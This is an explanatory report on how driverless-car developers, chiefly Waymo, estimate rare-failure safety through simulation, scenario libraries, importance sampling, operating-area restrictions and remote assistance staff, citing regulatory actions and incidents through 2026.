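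The results depend on how the model represents people's reactions. It simulates a single response for each road user, although a real driver might be looking at a phone and react differently. In the one simulated head-on collision, Waymo's car stopped in its lane, and the analysts assumed that the wrong-way driver was impaired and would keep going, hitting it at 29 mph. Each simulation lasts only a few seconds, which limits the error such assumptions can cause, but Schwall and colleagues still call the results informative rather than definitive.

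### Scenario libraries

Takeovers happen by chance, so developers also build scenario libraries, fixed collections of situations on which they test each new software version. PEGASUS, a German research project on motorway driving, introduced three levels of detail for describing a scenario:

| Level | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | A description in words | A car cuts in ahead on a motorway |
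| Logical | Parameters and their ranges | Gap of 5 to 50 metres, speed difference of 0 to 40 km/h |
| Concrete | One value for each parameter | Gap of 12 metres, speed difference of 20 km/h |

Engineers can run and repeat only the concrete scenarios. ISO 34502, an international standard from 2022, uses the same levels. It lets developers set the target as either a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour or the performance of a model driver in the same scenario.

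The parameters soon give too many combinations to test them all. ISO 34502 suggests dividing the possibilities into groups that should produce similar behaviour and testing representatives of each, and Waymo does this. If a car pulls out of a driveway, for instance, it makes little difference whether the road has three lanes or five, but a parked van that hides the driveway matters a lot. The weakness is that engineers have to decide in advance which details don't matter. Before Koopman's team found a perception system that had trouble with yellow clothing, many engineers might have left out the colour of a pedestrian's jacket.

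To prepare for San Francisco and central Phoenix, Waymo started with its library for the Phoenix suburbs, then searched recorded driving for differences. Dense pedestrian crowds were 50 times as common in San Francisco, so engineers added scenarios in which someone breaks out of a crowd into the road. They also added one in which a person jumps from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. The final library had more than 13,000 scenarios.

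Waymo then checked the library against its road tests. It reviewed 419 takeovers after which the car, in simulation, collided because another road user moved unexpectedly. The library had no matching scenario for 106 of them, or 25%. Vehicles leaving driveways and parking spaces in new ways accounted for 46 of the 106. Waymo added the missing scenarios, but the next few hundred simulated collisions might include others. The share missing in each review is a useful measure of how complete the library is, much like the Good-Turing estimate for new kinds of situation.

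Even a complete library wouldn't give a crash rate, because it doesn't include the probability of each scenario. Suppose a library has 100 scenarios. One car fails a single scenario that occurs once every 10,000 miles, and another fails ten scenarios that each occur once every 10 million miles. The first car passes 99% of the library and the second passes 90%, yet the first fails 100 times as often on the road. Kusano and colleagues accept this limit and don't use their library to estimate a crash rate.

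On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonises vehicle rules adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). Regulation 185 covers cars, buses and lorries (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Manufacturers have to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and the system must drive at least as well as a competent human (UN News, 2026), so the rules don't rely on a list of tests.

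According to a GlobalAutoRegs summary of the forum's March session, the drafts relied more on a safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict tests with pass marks. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to tune a car to known tests, but it also makes approval depend more on how well each authority can judge a safety case.

### Reconstructed crashes and the attentive driver

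Records of human crashes are a good source of scenarios that are known to happen. Waymo obtained records for most of the 107 fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who the client was, reconstructed these crashes from police reports, photographs and vehicle data. Waymo then replaced one driver at a time with its own software in simulation, as Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues report in *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021).

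The final set had 72 crashes. In 52 simulations, Waymo's software replaced the driver whose unexpected move had led to the crash, and it avoided every collision. In another 39, it replaced the driver who had to respond. It avoided 82% of those collisions and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining three cases (8%), another vehicle hit the car from behind, much as in the original crash.

The perfect score is less informative than the responder result, because a car that is never driven drunk, never speeds and never runs red lights will avoid starting many fatal crashes. But the drivers in the responder crashes may have been drunk or distracted, so Waymo also tested its model of a sober, attentive driver. The model's reaction time depends on how quickly the danger becomes apparent, and its braking and steering are based on recordings of human near-crashes. It brakes at up to 8.3 metres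 per second squared, and where there is room it also tries swerving left and right. Waymo keeps the best of these outcomes, which gives the model an advantage over any human driver.

Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues' *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the two in the 16 responder cases where Waymo's car had to brake or swerve urgently:

| | Collisions prevented | Reduction in serious-injury risk |
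|---|---|---|
| Waymo's software | 12 of 16 (75%) | 93% |
| Attentive human model | 10 of 16 (62.5%) | 84% |

A difference of two collisions is too small to show that Waymo's car prevents more collisions than the model, although the car had a lower injury risk in each case. The model also started each conflict at the speed and position that Waymo's car had reached, so the comparison covers only the last-moment response. In 20 other responder cases, Waymo's car avoided the collision without an urgent manoeuvre, which suggests that its ordinary driving prevented more crashes than its last-moment responses did.

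Waymo tests its software against a similar model in a library of 13,000 scenarios, divided into 35 groups such as vehicles cutting across the car's path. In each group, the software must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious injuries. It passed before the launches in San Francisco and central Phoenix. Even a simple count of collisions needed interpretation, though. In one group of pedestrian scenarios, a new version did slightly worse than the old one because it braked early where the old one had driven closely past the person. Waymo judged the new behaviour more cautious and released it.

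Crash records leave out the dangerous moments that human drivers handled well. They also can't include mistakes that only a driverless car would make, such as driving around a school bus to get out of its way. Preventing 82% of a sample of human crashes therefore doesn't mean a fleet would have 82% fewer crashes.

### Accelerated evaluation

Accelerated evaluation can recover the true crash rate by a method called importance sampling.

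Let *x* stand for everything that can vary in a simulated drive, and let *P(x)* be its probability in real traffic. *C(x)* is 1 if the car crashes in that drive and 0 if it doesn't. The crash rate is:

crash rate = Σ P(x) × C(x)

Now choose different probabilities for the test, *q(x)*, that favour dangerous drives. Multiplying and dividing by *q(x)* leaves the sum unchanged:

crash rate = Σ q(x) × [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × C(x)

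This is the average of [P(x) ÷ q(x)] × C(x) over drives chosen with the test probabilities. Engineers can therefore run *n* such drives, give each crash a weight of *P(x)* ÷ *q(x)*, add up the weights and divide by *n*. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it would be right on average over many repetitions, as long as the test has some chance of producing every drive that could end in a crash on the road.

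Suppose another driver cuts in sharply in front of a driverless car on one drive in 10,000. The car crashes in 1% of those cases and never otherwise, so its true rate is one crash per million drives. Direct testing would take about 100 million drives to produce 100 crashes.

In the accelerated test, half of the drives include a sharp cut-in. Out of 20,000 drives, about 10,000 include one and 100 end in a crash. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001 ÷ 0.5, or 0.0002:

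estimated crash rate = 100 × 0.0002 ÷ 20,000 = 1 per million drives

With 100 crashes, the margin of error is about 20% in either case, but the accelerated test needs 5,000 times fewer drives.

An unbiased estimate can still mislead a developer who runs the experiment only once. Suppose the car also crashes in one in a million ordinary drives, which doubles its true rate to two per million. The 10,000 ordinary drives in the test have only a 1% chance of including such a crash. In 99 experiments out of 100, the estimate will be about one per million, half the true rate. In the other one, a single crash with a weight of 2 will raise the estimate to about 101 per million. The average across experiments is correct, but nearly every individual result is too low, which is why choosing *q* well is the hard part.

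### Training traffic to be dangerous

A drive contains thousands of moments at which other vehicles could do something dangerous. If a simulator changed the probabilities at all of them, the weights would vary too much for the estimate to be useful. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) describes a simulation in which traffic behaves normally except at selected moments, when one nearby vehicle may make a dangerous manoeuvre. A hand-designed formula picks the vehicle and the manoeuvre, and a neural network sets the probability.

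The network learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries different probabilities and receives a score. Each crash lowers the score according to the crash's weight, so the network learns to make the likely causes of crashes more frequent in the test. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress on a related task, because nearly every moment of driving is irrelevant to crashes. This is the curse of rarity that Liu and Feng described. Dense reinforcement learning removes the irrelevant moments from the training data and joins the rest. On a simulated two-lane highway, it removed 99.78% of them.

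When the network was trained on drives that it controlled itself, the data left out some crashes that its own manoeuvres didn't cause, so the resulting test underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues fixed this by collecting the data with a separate, unchanging rule that made the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

They measured the speed-up by the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%:

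| Test | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated highway, two lanes, 400 metres | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated highway, three lanes, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated German roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

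In the first test, crashes were about 20,000 times as common in the trained traffic as in ordinary traffic. The speed-up was only about a tenth of that because the crashes had unequal weights, so it took more of them to reach the same precision.

To check the result, Feng and colleagues ran 234 million simulated drives in ordinary traffic. The two estimates agreed, as did the mixes of crash types. However, at the measured rate, those drives would have produced only about 37 crashes, so the check could have missed an error of about 20%, and larger errors for individual crash types.

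The track figures need more caution. A real Lincoln drove around the tracks among virtual vehicles whose positions it received by radio, so the test covered planning and control but not whether the sensors would have detected those vehicles. The team also used simpler models of traffic on the track, because even 10,000 laps would have been too many for a university group. The speed-up of more than 100,000 times applies to that simplified traffic.

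### Learned world models

Feng and colleagues varied how vehicles moved and the shape of the road, but they didn't vary the weather or add strange objects. World models could do both. A world model is a neural network that has learned how scenes change and can generate what a car's sensors would record as it drives through them.

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model in February. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose Google DeepMind model trained on a huge variety of videos, to generate matching camera images and lidar data (distances measured with laser light). Engineers can change the weather with a written instruction, move other road users, turn a dashcam video into a simulation, or send the car down a different route from the one it recorded. Older methods that rebuild a scene from recordings break down when the car strays too far from the recorded route, because they have no images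 of what it would see there.

Waymo can simulate events whether or not its fleet has encountered them, and its examples include a tornado, an elephant and a car-sized tumbleweed. Such tests can reveal a failure, but they can't establish a crash rate without an estimate of how often the event happens. In *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) warn that an event isn't credible just because a model can generate it.

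The choice of variation matters too. Another of Waymo's examples is a flooded cul-de-sac with furniture floating in it. Two months later, one of its cars drove into floodwater in San Antonio because of a fault that affected cars only on faster roads. A test in a cul-de-sac would probably have missed that fault.

Zeng and Dong warn of drift in longer scenes, which arises because a world model typically generates each moment from the one before it. Waymo has a more efficient version of its world model for longer scenes, such as two vehicles negotiating a narrow street, but its announcement doesn't report how closely the car's behaviour in generated scenes matches its behaviour on real roads.

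### What the simulator assumes

The main objection to all these methods is that engineers supply the probabilities and the behaviour of other road users. Importance sampling corrects for the difference between *P* and *q*, but it can't detect a mistake in *P*. Each row below changes one fact about the road in the cut-in example and leaves the simulator as it was:

| What is true on the road | True crashes per million drives | Simulator's estimate |
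|---|---|---|
| Everything matches the simulator | 1 | 1 |
| Sharp cut-ins are five times as common | 5 | 1 |
| Real drivers cut in more abruptly, so 5% of cut-ins end in a crash | 5 | 1 |
| A ladder also falls off a lorry once in 200,000 drives, and the car hits it half the time | 3.5 | 1 |

Running more tests in an unrealistic simulator would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong. Feng and colleagues ran into an extreme case of this with SUMO, the open-source traffic simulator they used. Its standard driver models are designed never to crash, so the researchers had to replace them with models based on recordings of real drivers.

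Developers can check how much an error in a scenario's assumed probability matters without running new tests. For example, they can recalculate the weights with cut-ins five times as common and see how much the estimate changes. If a plausible change in one probability moves the car from passing to failing, they know to measure that probability more carefully. Unrealistic behaviour in the simulation is harder to correct, because it changes which drives end in a crash.

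Recalculation can't account for a ladder in the road if the simulator never produces one, because there is no weight to adjust. Ma and colleagues point out that better calibration can't recover a hazard that the model doesn't represent. Real roads include such hazards whether or not anyone has thought of them. Developers can address this gap by continuing to compare the simulator with new road events, as Waymo did when it found that a quarter of its simulated collisions were missing from its library.

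### Checking a simulator against the road

*Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) states that neither simulation nor actual driving is enough alone, and that the company uses track tests to check its simulator's assumptions. Before each new driverless launch described by Kusano and colleagues, Waymo repeated about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a track with the same software. The simulator had to produce at least as many collisions as the track. In most scenarios, the simulated car also had to be level with or ahead of the real one, which would leave it no more room to stop than the real car had.

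These conditions make the simulator err on the side of caution, but the check has gaps. Because the car might hit its target, Waymo could use only soft ones, such as mannequins of pedestrians and cyclists. The check therefore provides little evidence about collisions with other vehicles, which made up 52% of the library. Comparing total collisions could also hide errors if the simulator produced too many collisions in some scenarios and too few in others.

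Waymo also ran the whole library about ten times with the same software. The share of scenarios ending in a collision nearly always stayed within 1.5 percentage points. A larger change between two software versions is therefore probably not due to random variation between runs, but a simulator can produce the same error every time.

Another check is to replay a drive known to have gone well, as Ghosh and colleagues did with their roadworks scenes. This catches misplaced lanes and objects, but it can also reject good scenes. Human driving in a standard set of difficult recordings scores 85 in the same simulator, below the pass mark of 90 that Ghosh and colleagues used. A strict threshold may therefore leave a library with too few of the difficult situations that matter most for testing.

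The most convincing check is to predict a rate before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards. The UN rules support this by requiring manufacturers to monitor and report their systems' performance in service. A draft guidance document listed by GlobalAutoRegs covers how to assess a simulation's credibility. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls operational experience the "true test".

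An operator can quickly check a simulator's predicted rate of minor collisions against real driving, but checking its predicted rate of deaths would take years. Schwall and colleagues reported 47 contacts, or one every 130,000 miles. If a simulator predicted that rate for a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the operator would expect about 31 contacts a week and would notice within a week or two if there were twice as many.

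## Restricting where and when the cars drive

A developer can lower a car's failure rate without improving its software by keeping the car out of the situations it handles worst. The operational design domain defines where and when the car may drive, and an operator can tighten these limits for as little as an afternoon, for example by pausing service during a storm.

### How limits remove part of the tail

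Each kind of limit removes different rare situations. If the cars stay within a mapped area, engineers can check every junction in advance. Excluding snow avoids hidden lane lines and much longer braking distances. Staying off freeways avoids high-speed merges and closed lanes next to fast traffic, but it excludes roads with no junctions and very few pedestrians.

A speed cap gives the car more room to respond to hazards, though it doesn't remove them. A car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 25 metres to stop from 30 mph and 99 metres from 65 mph.

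How much a limit lowers the failure rate depends on where the failures are concentrated. Suppose a fleet drives 100 million miles a year and has 20 serious failures, half of them in the hardest 10% of its miles:

| | Miles | Serious failures | Failures per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard miles | 10 million | 10 | 1.00 |
| All other miles | 90 million | 10 | 0.11 |
| Whole service | 100 million | 20 | 0.20 |

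If the operator drops the hard miles, the number of failures halves and the rate falls by 44%, from 0.20 to 0.11 per million miles. In general:

new rate ÷ old rate = (1 − share of failures removed) ÷ (1 − share of miles removed)

The example assumes that a hard mile is nine times as risky as any other and that the operator can tell in advance which miles are hard. If every mile were equally risky, dropping 10% of the miles would remove 10% of the failures and leave the failure rate unchanged. Even in the example, the improvement is only about a quarter of a nine. To gain a whole nine by dropping 10% of the miles, the operator would have to find miles that contained 91% of the failures.

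Restriction can also move risk elsewhere. If the cars replace the hard miles with the same distance on easier roads, the fleet still drives 100 million miles and has about 11 failures instead of 10. If passengers drive the hard miles themselves, they face the risks of human driving.

### Waymo's expansion

Waymo began driverless tests in the Phoenix suburbs in 2017. Arizona largely left that decision to the company. In October 2018, Waymo received California's first permit to test without a safety driver. The permit covered city streets, rural roads and highways with speed limits of up to 65 mph, day and night, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018), but the cars had to stay within parts of Mountain View, Palo Alto and three neighbouring towns. Waymo planned to expand the area "as we gain confidence and experience", Automotive Fleet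 reported.

It is unclear how much Waymo had to prove to get that permit. Noack (2018), in *Waymo Presses Ahead On Driverless Testing*, reported that Waymo appeared to have written the whole permit document, which showed little of how regulators had examined the company's plans.

Waymo opened its driverless service in Phoenix to the public in 2020, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. It began driverless operation in San Francisco in 2022, after its software passed the comparison with a model of an attentive human driver in the library of 13,000 scenarios. To charge for driverless rides there, it also needed approval from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. CPUC's *Draft Resolution TL-19144* lists the main requirements as an active DMV deployment permit and a plan to minimise risk to passengers.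 Waymo applied in December 2022, and the CPUC approved the application in August 2023.

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. That month the DMV also approved a larger operating area in California. Waymo then had to send the CPUC a revised passenger safety plan, with the DMV's approval attached, before it could extend its paid service.

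By then, Waymo was also carrying passengers in Austin and Atlanta, which are much wetter than Phoenix, and testing in New York, which regularly gets snow. A year later, Aguilar Prieto (2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*) counted 13 operating areas, five of which had offered freeway rides. Paoletto (2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*) put the total at 15 cities and reported that Waymo expands by running closed-course trials, then testing in phases on public roads.

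California now requires more evidence each time an operator expands its service. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, an early 2026 draft of the rules adopted that April, requires an operator to apply before it adds a type of road or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, changes its hours or removes a weather restriction. For a light vehicle, the application requires 25,000 test miles and an updated safety case. The adopted text also bars any deployment until the DMV has approved an application.

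Meeting the mileage requirement proves little by itself. By the rule of three, 25,000 miles without a police-reported crash would rule out only crash rates above one per 8,300 miles, about 36 times the human rate, so nearly all of the evidence has to come from the safety case.

### Cruise's night-time service

Cruise accepted narrower limits than Waymo in return for removing the safety driver sooner. The California DMV (2021) issued deployment permits to both companies on September 30, 2021. Cruise's permit allowed driverless service in parts of San Francisco from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. at up to 30 mph. Waymo's permit allowed speeds of up to 65 mph in parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, but required a safety driver.

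Cruise's cars met less traffic and fewer pedestrians at night, but the hours that are easiest for the software are not always the safest. Human drivers have far more fatal crashes per mile on weekend nights than on weekday daytimes, partly because more people drive drunk. The speed cap was a more dependable protection because it reduced the harm from many kinds of mistake. But it would not have prevented the worst part of Cruise's 2023 crash, when the car dragged the pedestrian at less than 8 mph.

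Driverless lorries face almost the opposite restrictions to early robotaxis. The DMV's draft confines them to specified routes and generally keeps them off streets with speed limits of 25 mph or less, except on the shortest route between a freeway and a depot or similar site. Aurora therefore needs its lorries to drive well on freeways from the start, whereas Waymo could add freeway driving later. Aurora has been testing self-driving lorries in Texas since 2025, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

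### What limits can't exclude

Some dangerous events can happen anywhere. A child can run into a quiet street in perfect weather, another driver can run a red light, and a crash can leave somebody trapped under the car. An operator could avoid some school buses by stopping service at pick-up times, as the Austin school district asked Waymo to do, but it couldn't run a city service without encountering pedestrians.

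Operators can use a map to keep a car inside a permitted area, and the DMV's draft requires them to certify that their cars can't drive themselves outside it. But rain, fog and new roadworks can appear inside that area during a trip, so the draft also requires operators to explain how the car will react to conditions it isn't designed for, such as by seeking a minimal risk condition.

To respond in time, the car has to measure the condition, compare it with the limit, estimate whether the condition will last and then choose where to go. If heavy rain starts when a car is travelling at 65 mph two miles from the next exit, the car will be outside its domain for almost two minutes before it can leave the freeway. The operator should therefore set the limit well short of the worst conditions the car can handle.

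A car must also recognise the conditions it is supposed to avoid. Banning cars from construction zones does not help if they miss the closure signs, as Waymo's did in Phoenix. Developers therefore need training data from those conditions even if they never intend the car to drive in them.

False alarms make this harder. Suppose one trip in 1,000 runs into conditions outside the domain, and a detector catches 95% of these cases but raises a false alarm on 1% of the other trips. In 100,000 trips, it would catch 95 of the 100 real cases and interrupt 999 trips unnecessarily. About 91% of the interruptions would be needless, so an operator might be tempted to make the detector less sensitive, which would cause it to miss more real cases.

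Warnings from outside the car can help. Under rules the California DMV announced in April 2026, local emergency officials can send companies an electronic order to keep out of an area. Companies then have two minutes to direct their cars to leave. But officials can send the order only after they learn of the danger.

### Weather limits after the San Antonio flood

Several times in 2026, Waymo responded to a problem by restricting where or when its cars could drive. On April 20, the day the San Antonio car drove into floodwater, Waymo added weather controls and changed its cars' maps. These measures narrowed the "approved scope of operation", the term used in Waymo's recall report to NHTSA, to keep the cars away from faster roads that were likely to flood.

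This kind of repair is fast. The new limits covered every affected car the same day, whereas the software update for freeway construction zones began four weeks after the May incidents. But the flood limits did not correct the cars' response to deep water, so a car could still make the same mistake if a flood came at a time or place the limits did not cover. In a letter dated May 11, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA treated the limits as an interim remedy and required an amended report describing the final one.

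### The withdrawal from freeways

Waymo restricted freeway driving three times in seven months. The first restriction came after its cars entered construction zones in Phoenix in April. Waymo lifted that restriction after improving how the cars learned of closures and responded to them. It imposed another on May 19, the day after the Bay Area incidents. According to NHTSA's recall report, Waymo began to resume freeway driving on June 25, nine days after it started installing the new software.

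Waymo's cars returned to freeways gradually. Holt (2026) reported on July 29 in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* that they were starting to return. A day later, Barmann (2026) expected them back on Bay Area freeways within days in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*.

The third restriction came from California's DMV, which barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways beginning November 11. Earlier that month, three Waymos had entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police traffic break on Interstate 280. A spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that Waymo's driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working.

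The order applies to Waymo's permits for both deployment and driverless testing, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order doesn't apply. The company continued its service on surface streets and its freeway tests with people behind the wheel, Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

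The DMV's draft rules let the department issue such an order immediately when it finds an imminent hazard. The order can reduce the fleet's size, hours or operational design domain, or require a test driver in each car. To have the restriction lifted, the operator can submit data on how it has corrected the problem, and the department must lift the restriction once it is satisfied. The draft sets no mileage or maximum failure rate for that decision.

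According to Potter, Waymo must show that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the DMV has given no timeline. Later in November, Waymo issued its recalls for closed lanes and police hand signals. Sinkewicz (2026) reported the recalls on November 21 in *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*.

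The ban also makes it slower to gather evidence that a repair works. In the autumn, Waymo's cars had 11 closed-lane incidents in 40 days. If incidents were independent, about 11 days at the same mileage without an incident would show, with 95% confidence, that the rate had fallen. A test fleet that drove a tenth as far would need about 110 days to show this, and about three years to show a tenfold improvement. Because the incidents came in clusters, these times are probably too short. Waymo could get evidence faster by staging closures on a track and sending test cars to known roadworks.

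### Whether restriction solves the problem or postpones it

The case for restriction is that it limits harm while developers learn, and that they can relax the limits as the evidence improves. Waymo's growth on surface streets supports this. Waymo took about five years to go from driverless tests in the Phoenix suburbs to driverless operation in San Francisco, but then expanded from five cities in November 2025 to 13 or 15 a year later. It probably couldn't have expanded so quickly if it had needed to learn each city's rare situations from scratch.

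The opposing view is that restricting where the cars drive postpones the hardest work, and Waymo's experience on freeways gives this view some support. Waymo had tested on public roads for more than 15 years before it opened freeways to passengers, but within six months it had to restrict freeway service because its cars drove into roadworks. Years of safe driving on city streets had not prepared the cars well enough for closed freeway lanes. Waymo also had a commercial reason to open easier places first, since it could earn fares there before it solved the harder problems.

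Restricting where and when the cars drive is sound engineering when developers keep testing outside the current limits with safety drivers, on tracks and in simulation. If they stop that testing, their fleet can drive millions more miles without them learning much about the situations that the limits exclude.

Restriction also makes safety figures harder to apply to new places. In the example above, the restricted fleet has 0.11 serious failures per million miles. If the same fleet, with the same software, moved to a city where 30% of the miles were hard and drove all of them, its rate would be about 0.38, or 3.4 times as high.

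Operators could reduce this problem by publishing mileage and failures broken down by road type, speed range and weather. Analysts could then reweight the failure rates to match a new city's mix of driving. But if the fleet has never driven in snow, analysts have no snow rate to use, and the operator has to start collecting that evidence with a safety driver in the car.

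## Using remote staff for situations the car cannot resolve

Even inside its operational design domain, a driverless car will encounter situations it cannot resolve, and it can then request help from remote staff. This lets a developer start a driverless service before its software can handle every rare situation. The arrangement works only if the car detects when it needs help, someone is available to respond, and the response is correct.

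In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven US companies how they use remote staff: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. Their replies are the fullest public account of the work. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares remote staff at Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, to a dispatcher giving information to a human lorry driver.

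### One request, step by step

Motional's reply uses the example of a car that arrives at a passenger pickup area with unusual traffic controls. A request like this goes roughly as follows:

1. The car's software recognises that the situation is ambiguous and brings the car to a safe stop.
2. The car sends a view of the scene and a proposed plan. In other cases it sends a question, such as whether a traffic light is red.
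3. The request goes to a remote agent. At Waymo, this is anyone who is free and certified for that type of request.
4. The agent looks at the scene and approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around the blockage.
5. The software compares the suggestion with what the sensors detect at that moment, then follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The agent moves on to another car. If the advice has not solved the problem, the first car stays where it is and the company can send somebody to it.

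Waymo's cars do not always stop when they request help, and they keep trying to resolve the situation while they wait. Waymo told Markey that agents answer in "a matter of seconds" on average and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. The cars also send requests in some cases where they could confidently proceed. The number of requests is therefore much higher than the number of times a car was stuck.

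A separate US team at Waymo handles crashes and talks to the police. After a Waymo hit a student in Santa Monica, California, an agent in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the NTSB. The student reported minor injuries.

### Advice and remote driving

Six of the seven companies told Markey that their staff do not drive the cars. Tesla, the seventh, wrote that an operator may take direct control as a last resort, so that a car in a bad position does not have to wait for someone to come and move it. The car must be moving at 2 mph or less when the operator takes over, and the operator can drive it no faster than 10 mph.

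Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering held at fixed angles. As of February 2026, Waymo had used it only in training.

The table combines the letters with the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also draws on follow-up questions to the companies. The delay is the time a signal takes to travel one way between the car and the agent.

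| Company | The most that remote staff can do | One-way delay in milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Give information or advice | Not given |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve a driving choice | 100–140, at worst 500 |
| Motional | Approve a plan or suggest a path | 300 from the car, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 |
| Tesla | Drive at up to 10 mph | Not given |
| Waymo | Suggest a path, or prompt a car to creep at 2 mph | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
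| Zoox | Suggest a path | At worst 333 |

Delay matters much more for remote driving than for remote advice. Suppose the picture takes a quarter of a second to reach a remote driver and the driver's command takes another quarter of a second to return. A car moving at 10 mph travels 2.2 metres in that half second, in addition to the distance it covers while the driver reacts. At 2 mph it travels less than half a metre.

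Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote advice. It still treats the extra 100 milliseconds of delay in communicating with Waymo's staff in the Philippines as a serious risk. That seems exaggerated for a car waiting at a junction, where waiting several seconds for a free agent matters far more.

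Remote driving has already caused crashes at low speed. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one in Austin in July 2025, when a remote operator took over, sped up, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence. A second followed in January 2026. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) counts a third in May, when a Tesla in Houston needed help to leave a dead-end street and hit a tree stump. The speed cap limits the harm, but Tesla has not published how often its operators drive, so nobody outside the company can tell whether three crashes is a lot.

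### How often the cars need help

All seven companies declined to tell Markey how often their cars use remote assistance. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility argued that the companies' numbers aren't comparable and could mislead. One company may indeed count every automatic query while another counts only the cases where an agent changed the car's plan, but a company could publish its definition with its figure.

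Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell. It would have fallen by almost 90% if every other kind of request had stayed as common as before, but risen slightly if the other kinds had become ten times as common.

Without the frequency, outsiders can't estimate how often bad advice puts somebody at risk:

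dangerous advice per mile = requests per mile × share answered wrongly × share of wrong answers the car fails to catch

If Waymo's cars needed an answer from remote staff every 30 miles and followed dangerously wrong advice once in 10,000 answers, they would follow such advice about 13 times in a week of 4 million miles.

In November 2023, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the company's cars were receiving remote assistance 2–4% of the time in complex urban driving. At that rate, 25 to 50 cars on the road would keep one agent busy.

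### What 70 agents can handle

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives enough figures to calculate an upper limit for its service. In February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars that drove more than 4 million miles a week. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, an assumed figure, then:

70 agents × 604,800 seconds a week ÷ 30 seconds ≈ 1.4 million requests a week

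4 million miles ÷ 1.4 million requests ≈ 2.8 miles per request

The agents could therefore serve at most one request every 2.8 miles. This limit does not measure how often the cars send requests. The 70 agents include the crash team, and some requests are only checks on whether a car is empty or clean.

At an average of 25 mph, 4 million miles a week means about 950 Waymos are moving at any moment. If they needed help at Cruise's rate, 2–4% of the time, they would keep 19 to 38 agents busy. Waymo's staffing is consistent with that rate, but also with a much lower one and plenty of agents in reserve.

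In practice the limit is lower than the ceiling, because requests arrive unevenly and some have to wait. The Danish engineer A. K. Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. If requests arrive independently and at random, then:

average wait = chance of having to wait × average session length ÷ (agents − average number busy)

For 70 agents and sessions that vary around an average of 30 seconds, Erlang's formulas give these waits:

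| Miles per request | Share of agents busy | Requests that wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 80% | 5% | 0.1 seconds |
| 3.1 | 90% | 29% | 1.2 seconds |
| 3.0 | 95% | 57% | 5 seconds |
| 2.9 | 99% | 90% | 39 seconds |

A large team can be busy 90% of the time and still answer quickly, because requests are independent and some tend to finish as others arrive. Small teams lose most of this advantage. If Waymo split the 70 agents into ten separate teams of seven, each also busy 90% of the time, the average wait would rise from 1.2 seconds to 31 seconds.

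The averages also don't reflect busy hours. If the fleet drove twice its average mileage on a Friday evening, the same 70 agents could handle at most one request every 5.7 miles. Waymo says it plans staffing by city and time of day, and that its cars need less help per mile as the software improves. As its fleet grows, Waymo will need that improvement or more staff. Rivers puts the whole fleet at 4,488 cars in November 2026, which would take about 105 agents at February's ratio.

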